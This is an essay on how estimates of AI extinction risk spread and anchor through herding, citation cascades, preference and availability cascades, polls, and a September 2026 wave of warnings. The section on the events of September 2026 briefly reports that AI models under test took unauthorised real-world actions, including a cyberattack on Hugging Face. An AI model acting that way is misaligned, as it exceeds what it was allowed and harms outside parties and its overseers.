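In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues traced the history of the range from one assessment to the next and asked what had justified it each time, without using a formal statistic. They found that scientists had kept the same numbers while changing their reasons for them and their interpretations of them. In 1990, for example, the models gave results from 1.9 to 5.2°C and the IPCC's best guess was 2.5°C instead of Charney's 3°C, but the range did not move. They called the range an "anchoring device".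 Lahn's *Boundary objects* describes their work as a study of a boundary object, something that different groups can use even though each understands it differently. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) worried that the IPCC's numbers had become anchored in policy-makers' minds and that a consensus might leave out the more extreme possibilities.

The range may also have lasted because it was right. Scientists can learn a lot about clouds and oceans without becoming any surer of the total warming, and new findings can cancel out. The IPCC did also change the range, raising the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returning it to 1.5°C in 2013.

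The range for climate sensitivity finally narrowed when scientists combined several kinds of evidence in one explicit calculation. In 2020 a team led by Steven Sherwood used studies of individual climate processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. They gave a two-in-three chance that the true value was between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and in 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. This lies entirely inside the range Charney's panel gave in 1979, so the panel's estimate was a good one even if later scientists deferred to it too much.

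The median in the AI Impacts surveys has similarly stayed at 5%. This may be because 5% has become the customary answer, or because the new evidence cancelled out. To find out which, someone would have to ask respondents for the reasons behind their number, as van der Sluijs did.

### Analysts who exaggerate their differences

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and within months everyone knows who was right. If their forecasts are close together, they may be herding, but they may also have read the same company reports. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that separates the two:

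1. For each forecast, find the consensus, meaning the average of the forecasts that other analysts had already published.
2. Among the forecasts above the consensus, count the share that turned out higher than the actual earnings.
3. Among the forecasts below the consensus, count the share that turned out lower than the actual earnings.
4. Average the two shares to get a statistic, S.

Suppose the consensus forecast is earnings of $1.00 a share, and an analyst concludes from her information that earnings are equally likely to be above or below $1.10. If she forecasts $1.10, she will overshoot half the time, and S for analysts like her will be 50%. If she lowers her forecast to $1.05 to stay near the crowd, actual earnings will usually be higher, so S falls below 50%. If she raises it to $1.20 to stand out, she will usually overshoot, so S rises above 50%.

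Shared information doesn't affect the result. A hundred analysts who have all read the same report and honestly say $1.10 will still overshoot half the time on average. Averaging the two shares also corrects for surprises that hit everyone. Suppose that in a normal year 60% of the high forecasts are too high and 60% of the low ones are too low, while in a boom those shares are 45% and 75%. The average, S, is 60% in both years.

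Bernhardt and his colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) found the same in Germany, using the same method. An analyst who repeats the consensus gives clients little reason to read her, so she may gain from exaggerating how far she differs from it. But S would also exceed 50% if analysts honestly trusted their own information too much, as participants in the urn experiments did.

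Other research, by contrast, suggests that analysts do herd. Jegadeesh and Kim, in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied recommendations to buy or sell and found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst moves away from the consensus than when one moves towards it. They concluded that analysts herd and that investors recognize this. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* examined how the spread of forecasts changed after mergers between brokerage houses, which alter the number of competing analysts. The changes suggested that analysts have an incentive to keep their forecasts close together. Analysts can therefore face pressure both towards and away from the consensus, and a coarse buy-or-sell recommendation may hide private information that an exact forecast reveals.

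Anti-herding, unlike copying or averaging, can push p(doom) estimates above the highest that anyone's evidence supports. Suppose most people in a field say 5%, and a researcher's own evidence supports 20%. If she doubles her distance from the consensus in log-odds, she will say 54%. A commentator whose evidence supports 1% would say about 0.2% if he did the same. Some very high and very low estimates may therefore come from people who want to be different, or who overrate the evidence that sets them apart.

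### How a claim gains authority through citation

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many papers state that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected every statement about this claim in the English-language medical literature and recorded which papers each one cited. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

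Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The same laboratory also produced two of the six critical papers, and other researchers neglected those too, so the bias was against the findings rather than the people who reported them.

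Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another. If ten papers each cite three reviews, and each review cites the same experiment, thirty paths lead from the ten papers to that experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. One review article, which contained no new data, lay on 63% of all paths. Readers who came across the claim everywhere were mostly seeing the same few experiments cited again, as in the theory of double counting.

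People also stated some claims more firmly as they repeated them. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that they come first. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although the study had found neither amyloid nor its precursor in three of its five patients. Those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths over ten years.

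To see the effect of the bias, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also cited the critical findings then available. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. He did not test the claim experimentally, and he thought only that the belief might be an information cascade. In theory, a cascade should collapse once contrary evidence comes out. This evidence had been in print for years, but the review articles never mentioned it, so many authors may not have known about it.

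He studied a single claim, so his work doesn't show how common such networks are. Bird Concept and Pace (2019) asked LessWrong readers that question in *Distribution of info-cascades across fields?* They offered prize money for good answers but got two comments and no answers. One commenter suggested that there are also anti-cascades, in which people avoid a subject because discussing it is in bad taste. The commenter's example was human-level AI "until recently".

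### "Half of AI researchers"

In the spring of 2023, a claim about AI researchers spread through talks and newspapers. In the version on technology critic Tristan Harris's website, half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim to the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

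That summer AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The question that Sundin identified as the source asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or equally permanent and severe disempowerment. It received 162 answers, of which 81 were 10% or higher. So the "half" is accurate for those who answered that question, but the claim changed as people repeated it.

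| Where the claim appeared | What it said | How it differs from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's website | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from failure to control AI | Leaves out disempowerment and treats 162 respondents as the whole field |
| An article in *Time* by the physicist Max Tegmark | Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction | Also leaves out the failure of control |
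| An article in the *New York Times* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari | "Over 700 top academics" answered | Gives the total for the whole survey; 162 answered this question |
| If Anyone Builds It | 48% of 738 conference attendees gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome | Uses a different question, which 559 people answered; they were authors, not just attendees |

These changes resemble what Greenberg found. People kept the number but altered its meaning, and they mostly chose the question with the more alarming answer. Another 149 people gave the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and their median was only 5%. Harris, Tegmark and Harari all drew on the same 162 answers, so a reader who treated them as separate sources and raised her estimate after each article would be counting those answers three times.

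Sundin's correction is also flawed. He divided 162 by 4,271 and reported a response rate of 4%, which wrongly implies that nearly everyone who saw the question ignored it. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that different people got different questions, so many of the 738 respondents never saw this one. In the 2023 survey, people answered nearly all the questions they saw, and 95% of those who started reached the end, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 survey's overall response rate of 17% is therefore a better guide, though it is still low. Even if the respondents were typical, sampling error means the true share could be anywhere between about 42% and 58%.

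Although people repeated the claim carelessly, it held up fairly well. When AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This supports the claim only to the extent that the respondents represent the field.

The claim doesn't cover very high estimates, for which Sundin gives a more useful figure. Of the 559 people who divided 100% among five possible outcomes in 2022, 50 (9%) put at least half on the worst one. *2022 AI expert survey results* adds that a quarter gave that outcome 0%. Summarizing the survey as "half say 10%" leaves out both groups.

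Nobody measured whether hearing the claim changed anyone's p(doom), but the median in the AI Impacts survey a few months later had not moved.

### What carries over to p(doom)

The test for excess agreement requires error margins, which hardly anyone gives with a p(doom). Without them, researchers can't tell whether two colleagues at 25% and 30% are suspiciously close. Nobody can calculate S for extinction forecasts, because it requires known outcomes. Researchers could calculate it for the same people's short-term forecasts, such as next year's scores on AI tests, and learn who tends to stay close to the crowd and who tends to exaggerate their differences from it. But these people may behave differently when forecasting extinction, because those forecasts will never be scored.

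Feynman's creeping values suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the true value, because well-reasoned estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If people's estimates keep moving towards their group's average from the year before, they are either following the group or reacting slowly to evidence that the group took in faster. The test needs several dated estimates from each person. Hendrycks and Robins have each published two, which is more than most people have but too few for statistical analysis.

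A comparison like the one for Barnett needs only two estimates from the same person, one made before seeing someone else's figure and one made after. In a rare published example, Scott Alexander changed his estimate after reading the tournament results. He explained why, whereas Barnett's reasons can only be guessed at.

Citation tracing is the method best suited to AI risk estimates, because it needs neither outcomes nor repeated estimates. A researcher could follow a figure such as Hinton's 10 to 20% back through articles, lists and interviews, and note where someone dropped a definition or a time limit. This could show that fifty apparent sources trace back to three. It would miss figures that people pick up in conversation, and it can't show whether a reader who repeated a number also believed it.

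## Public statements and the media: the surge of September 2026

People can believe a risk estimate that they never state publicly. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public to avoid the consequences of honesty. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that this can make public opinion reverse suddenly. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, statements about AI and human extinction multiplied, and some observers thought such a reversal was under way.

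### Hidden views and small triggers

In Kuran's theory, people deciding what to say in public consider their reputation, the satisfaction of speaking their mind, and what the statement might achieve, which for one person is usually very little. Stating an unpopular view does less harm to a person's reputation as more people state it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will.

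Suppose that ten researchers at an AI company all privately put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. One will say so whatever the others do. Each of the other nine will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have spoken, and their thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows. Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 2 lowers it to 1, perhaps after a bad week at work. She speaks, which brings in the other person with a threshold of 2, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have spoken. Nine new statements of alarm appear that week, though every researcher still puts the risk at 20%.

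Kuran used the theory to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. People had known of their own discontent but did not realise their neighbours shared it. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three-quarters of East Germans told pollsters that the upheaval had taken them completely by surprise.

Once a view is popular, some people profess it without holding it, so a wave of statements may at first reveal hidden beliefs but later exaggerate how common they are. The statements may also change listeners' estimates, even if the speakers' own estimates haven't changed. If you had assumed that AI engineers were relaxed about the risk, and then learned that many of them privately put it at 20%, you would have some reason to raise your own estimate.

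### Repetition in the media

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the theory to the media in a 1999 article, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A news report about a danger makes it easier to recall, so more people worry aloud, and their worry becomes the subject of further reports. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to look callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an "availability cascade", and they called people who deliberately try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

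One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could give children cancer. Schools stopped serving apples, sales fell, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops. Kuran and Sunstein consider the danger grossly exaggerated. The public may have overreacted, but the Environmental Protection Agency also took the danger seriously. It had classed a breakdown product of Alar as a probable human carcinogen and had already announced plans to ban the chemical.

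Calling a reaction exaggerated requires an independent estimate of the risk. Toxicologists could supply one for Alar, but nobody can for AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic objects on different grounds, arguing that public fears partly express values. Lightning kills many more people than sharks do, but if people think a shark attack is a worse way to die, they aren't mistaken to spend more on preventing it. His objection applies more to how much people should worry or spend than to a p(doom), which is a claim about what will happen.

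Lichtenberg (2026) points out in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that an availability cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. People have no past examples of AI extinction to recall, so they might think instead of a film or a recent incident in which an AI system misbehaved. Such an incident is at least some evidence about the risk.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader scheme, the social amplification of risk framework. They compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through stations: the scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, and finally friends and colleagues. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal by choosing what to pass on and how dramatically to present it. The public's reaction then has its own consequences, such as new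 laws or lost sales, which can start the process again.

The framework is a useful checklist for following a number like Hubinger's 10% from his post to a newspaper and then into private conversation. But it is hard to imagine evidence against it, because it can be used to explain any rise in alarm as amplification by the stations and any fall as attenuation. To be falsifiable, it would have to predict which stations will amplify a risk and which will attenuate it, and someone would have to measure the signal before it reached them. The experiments in which people retold warnings along a chain did this for one kind of station, the individual.

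### When everyone else looks calm

The opposite effect is just as well documented. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If people behaved the same way in company, at least one member of a group of three should report it almost every time:

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

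Someone reported the smoke in only 38% of such groups. When a student sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke, the student reported it 10% of the time. The students hid their own uncertainty and took one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Yudkowsky used this experiment in a 2017 essay to argue that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm, which lets everybody leave the building without embarrassment. If he is right, the public's apparent calm is little evidence that AI is safe, because many people may be waiting for a cue.

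### Exaggerating to be heard

A speaker may also state a figure higher than the one they believe. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 20% and is talking to someone at 1%, who discounts alarming claims and gives the researcher's log-odds only half the weight. If the researcher says 20%, the listener moves to about 5%. To get the listener to 20%, the researcher has to say 86%. If listeners notice the exaggeration and cut the weight to a quarter, the researcher has to say 99.97%.

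In this example, two very high estimates circulate and nobody believes either of them. People with low estimates have an incentive to understate them, for example if they sell AI and think the public is too nervous. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when speakers and listeners want different things and speakers face no penalty for what they say, listeners can't take exact statements at face value, and only vaguer ones remain informative. The career adviser at 80,000 Hours had noticed the incentive to exaggerate through her own habit of discounting estimates from the Bay Area. If exaggeration is common, people should give lower figures in anonymous surveys than they do in public.

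### The events of September 2026

In the spring of 2026, public discussion of catastrophic AI risk had seemed to be fading. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published in March by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recalled the warnings of a few years earlier and said that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

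That summer, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents unnerved many researchers inside the companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. In August Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…* that Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, had called the chance of human extinction through AI "not zero". On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself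 was risky.

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) dates his resignation thread on X to 8 September, while Nolan dates it to 7 September. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions. Hubinger backed him the next day and made headlines by estimating a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

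Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and another colleague, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

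The thread drew over 110 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

Politicians of both American parties responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. When a reporter raised extinction with President Trump on 11 September, he said he had no concerns about it, and he was soon calling such fears a hoax. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, as did Elon Musk. Sanders and Casar formally presented their bill on 23 September.

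### Why this warning spread

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI, called the episode a preference cascade. He said that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon led many more to do so.

This fits politicians better than AI companies. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* lists public statements going back years, including Amodei's October 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization. An Anthropic employee seems to have risked little by giving 10% when the chief executive had already given a range of up to 25%. Admitting that the company had no plan for superintelligence was probably more awkward. Axios describes an online panic that began when millions of people discovered what researchers had been debating openly for years, which suggests that the public hadn't noticed these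 views, rather than that researchers had hidden them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face attack and AI breakthroughs in mathematics had dried out by September. He adds that fear is the simplest kind of story to spread. He also thinks there was some coordination. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, and Lambert suspects Coxon asked campaign groups to amplify the thread. An interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's popular podcast happened to come out on the same day. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, availability entrepreneurs were at work. But campaigners try to attract attention all the time, and Lambert believes nobody involved expected this result.

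Lambert's account of the estimates themselves comes closer to the cascade explanation. He says that people at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy", and that living among such colleagues inevitably distorts anyone's understanding of technical progress. He bases this on his own encounters and those of friends who work elsewhere. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but concedes that many of these researchers have predicted AI's abilities better than he has.

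Lichtenberg puts more weight on politics. The Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can safely express, had widened because voters had turned against the data centres that AI requires. Three polling organisations found that local opposition first became a majority in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents were worried about electricity prices. People already angry at AI companies may have been more receptive to the claim that these companies were endangering everyone. Sharma's warning may have spread less widely because he resigned just as opinion was turning, or because the summer's incidents hadn't happened yet.

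He also suggests that luck played a part. Cascades can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happen to share a post first. This is compatible with the other explanations, since anger about data centres could have made a cascade easier to start.

According to Axios, many saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Admitting that the company can't yet control its future product seems unlikely to attract investors, although companies must disclose serious risks before they sell shares. The available private figures don't suggest exaggeration either. The median in the February 2026 survey of leaders in the field was 25%, well above Hubinger's minimum, though it covered a longer period and a wider set of outcomes.

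Listeners discount what the companies say. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust creates an incentive to exaggerate, whether or not anyone acted on it.

### What AI researchers already believed

The rival readings make different predictions about what people would say in an anonymous survey.

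| Reading | Public statements | Anonymous estimates of people who saw the thread | Anonymous estimates of people who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation of hidden views | More | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Copying | More | Higher | Unchanged |
| New evidence | More | Higher | Higher |

The last row assumes that people who missed the thread still heard about the summer's incidents. The first row applies only to people who already had their own view, since an outsider may reasonably change their mind after learning what insiders believe.

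Surveys from before the event suggest that AI researchers were revealing views they already held rather than copying others, or at least that there was little to copy. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, half of those asked about losing control of AI put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 10% or more. Nolan notes that the typical answer was close to Hubinger's figure, though Hubinger's claim is stronger because he meant literal extinction within ten years. Even so, double-digit estimates were common among researchers four years before they alarmed the public.

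However, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on an earlier survey that asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. About 3% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, and many more concerned how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. Existential risk came up about as often in universities as in industry. If company employees had been hiding unusual alarm, one might expect industry researchers to have mentioned it more often. But the survey covered industry in general, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fraud or surveillance that is already happening.

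None of the four speakers, Hinton, Christiano, Hubinger and Marks, reported raising an estimate because of the thread. Hinton gave the same 10 to 20% in 2024 and in August 2026, so his comment to the BBC repeated an old view. Christiano was already alarmed in 2023, when he put the chance of an irreversibly bad outcome at 46%. But he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, so his talk of the "very near term" looks like a real change. He connected it to AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement, not to anything Coxon wrote. Hubinger and Marks described what they and their colleagues already believed.

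That is weak evidence against copying among experts, since people rarely announce that they have copied someone. Anonymous estimates made after September would be better evidence. In early summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median estimate of 1% for a catastrophe by 2030, assuming rapid progress. If the institute asked the panel again and the median had jumped towards 10%, that would suggest that the events of September had affected the experts, but it wouldn't separate Hubinger's influence from that of new evidence.

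The surge also had little to do with very high estimates. Hubinger's figure of 10% is a lower bound, so his own estimate may be well above that, but 10% was the number reported around the world. People who adopted it would have ended up far below 50%. They would have reached very high estimates only by adding several such warnings together as if each were new evidence.

### What the polls recorded

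Most of the 110 million views came from people who had never published a p(doom), and opinion polls are the only record of what such people thought. In April 2023, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question that November, and later surveys used the same or nearly the same wording, including one described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The polls at the bottom of the table used other wordings.

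| Date | Subject of the question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI ending the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% | YouGov |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | The same | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| June 2025 | The same | 43% | YouGov |
| October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely | Yahoo News/YouGov, in SmarterArticles |
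| 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | Politico/Public First, in SmarterArticles |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The question wording changed between polls, which may explain why the table seems to show alarm growing and peaking just after Coxon's thread. SmarterArticles cites the Politico poll as evidence that belief "rose on cue". The ten-point difference between October 2025 and September 2026 is too large to be sampling error, but the change of wording could account for all of it. Someone who puts extinction at 10% might well call that a moderate risk, yet would hardly call extinction "somewhat likely". Quinnipiac's wording is easier still to agree with, since respondents only had to be concerned that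 future systems could "potentially" threaten survival.

People also change the wording when they repeat a result. In the Politico poll, 17% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams combined the three groups in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and described their assessment of risk as fear.

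None of these answers is a probability. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. The answers also vary for reasons unrelated to famous resignations. Concern dropped seven points in the year to late 2024 and then rose seven points in about six months, so a seven-point rise in September 2026 would not have been unusual.

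The best-matched polls from before and after the surge are Quinnipiac's from March and September, which asked about AI's effect on everyday life rather than about extinction. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, little changed from March, so the surge did not noticeably worsen this general attitude. Respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%), although the week's warnings had a different emphasis. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, however, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, although they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

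Liberals had become more worried about extinction before September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If new evidence about AI had driven the change on its own, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they heard less of it or gave it less weight. The pattern looks more like the experiment by Macy and colleagues, in which people followed the early movers in their own party. The split persisted after Coxon's thread, even though Senators Cruz and Sanders agreed on the danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

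British opinion shifted more clearly during an earlier wave of warnings from scientists. Since 2016, YouGov had been asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and at first only 5% picked robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial…* (2023) describes a sudden rise after six years of tracking. The wording was the same, so the change in opinion was probably real. However, millions of people first used ChatGPT in the same year as the warnings, so the poll can't show how much of the rise was due to either. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was also rising in September 2026. Concern had little room to grow by then, because 75% of Britons had said in an earlier YouGov poll that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

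Answering a pollster takes almost no effort, so some of this concern may be shallow. SmarterArticles argues that "nothing happened" after the September warnings, and contrasts the polls with a protest in London that drew only about 300 people. But that protest took place in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people reacted to him. SmarterArticles is more apt when it describes readers who learn that they might all die and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. These readers resemble Latané and Darley's students, who each saw the smoke but also saw everyone else carry on with the questionnaire. Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were quietly making contingency plans, so people inside the companies may also have looked calmer than they were.

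### One episode and no comparison group

Even perfectly matched polls from August and late September could not isolate the effect of Coxon's thread. In the same few weeks, OpenAI released a powerful new model, its chief scientist warned about the pace of progress, Kokotajlo appeared on Rogan's podcast, and Sanders announced his bill. Any or all of these could have caused a rise in concern.

The usual remedy, comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't, works poorly here. Press coverage was so heavy that Americans who had heard nothing about the thread were probably people who avoid the news or take no interest in technology, and they would have differed from everyone else before September too. View counts don't help either, because one person can view a post many times and a view doesn't mean that anyone read to the end.

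Analysts are also explaining an event that they chose because it was remarkable. Lichtenberg counts at least five prominent resignations or collective warnings since 2023, most of them with much the same message. Suppose that each had a 10% chance of taking off for no particular reason. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If Leike's thread in 2024 had set off the surge instead, commentators would have found reasons for that timing too, such as the recent turmoil on OpenAI's board. Salganik and colleagues could compare eight separate groups of participants in their music experiment, but September 2026 happened only once, so nobody can check how often the same thread, posted to the same public, would have stopped spreading after a million views.

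## How to test whether a cascade produced an estimate

Since the events of September 2026 can't be repeated, researchers could follow a few hundred people who discuss AI with one another and record every estimate they give. Even if friends in this group had similar estimates that usually rose together, that would not show that one had influenced the other.

### The reflection problem

Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they had similar characters and surroundings to begin with. The economist Charles Manski named the difficulty of telling which the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compared it to watching a person and a mirror image move at almost the same time. Without knowing some optics, you couldn't tell, however long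 you watched, whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

An earlier draft, Manski (1991), contains a simple model that makes the problem concrete. Measure everyone's log-odds from those of a typical outsider, so that an outsider scores 0. Then

person's estimate = b × (group's average estimate) + own causes

Here b is the pass-through, and "own causes" are everything that would move the person even without hearing the others' estimates, such as private evidence or a gloomy temperament. Averaging both sides over the whole group gives

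group's average estimate = (average of own causes) ÷ (1 − b)

If a group's average is one unit above the outsiders', its odds are ten times as high. The members' own causes account for the full unit if b is 0, half a unit if b is 0.5, and a tenth of a unit if b is 0.9. All three cases produce the same average. Comparing the members with one another doesn't distinguish the cases either, because all the members face the same group average.

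A test of this kind can't rule out even the hypothesis that members only mirror their group, since a group's average always equals the average of its members. Manski also proved that researchers who don't already know whose opinions matter to a person can't work it out from behaviour. He thought this was why economists who doubt social influence and sociologists who consider it fundamental had never agreed.

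### Why timing doesn't settle it

Knowing who changed first is also not enough to show that one person influenced another. If Joey raises his estimate in March and his friend Ian raises his in April, Joey may not be the cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They begin with the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him. He might also say yes because they became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills makes both of them jump off bridges. Or they might both be on a bridge that is collapsing.

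The hidden taste for thrills causes the most trouble. For p(doom), the equivalent might be a readiness to take abstract arguments seriously. Joey's March estimate is evidence of how strongly he has this trait. Because people choose friends like themselves, it is also evidence of how strongly Ian has it, and Ian's trait affects his April estimate. Joey's March estimate therefore predicts Ian's April estimate even if they never discuss AI. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries, so one student's weight gain appears to have caused the other's.

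Some researchers hoped to detect influence from one-sided relationships. If Ian follows Joey online but Joey doesn't follow Ian, influence can only run from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past should predict Ian's future better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence at all and found this asymmetry anyway. The asymmetry can arise when people with followers differ from those followers in the hidden trait.

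Conversely, copying can look like an effect of people's characteristics. In another of their simulations, people of two types mostly knew others of their own type. Everyone made an initial choice by coin flip, then repeatedly copied someone they knew, picked at random. After a few hundred steps, one choice had become typical of one type, although type had no effect on anyone's choice. In one run the association later reversed. So if AI engineers gave higher estimates than economists, technical knowledge might appear to be the cause even if people in each profession had only copied one another.

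### How far influence can be overstated

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) measured the size of the error using unusually good data. It tracked the adoption of Go, a mobile service Yahoo launched in July 2007, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. The adoption patterns looked like contagion. After five months, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times that among a non-adopter's, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

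In an early two-week comparison, users with at least one friend who had adopted were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users. Aral and his colleagues then compared the same users with others who had been equally likely to have such a friend, judging by 46 characteristics such as location, type of phone and browsing habits. The ratio fell to about three. Overall, they found that the usual methods overstated influence by 300 to 700%. Influence could explain at most 49.8% of the adoptions by people whose friends had adopted.

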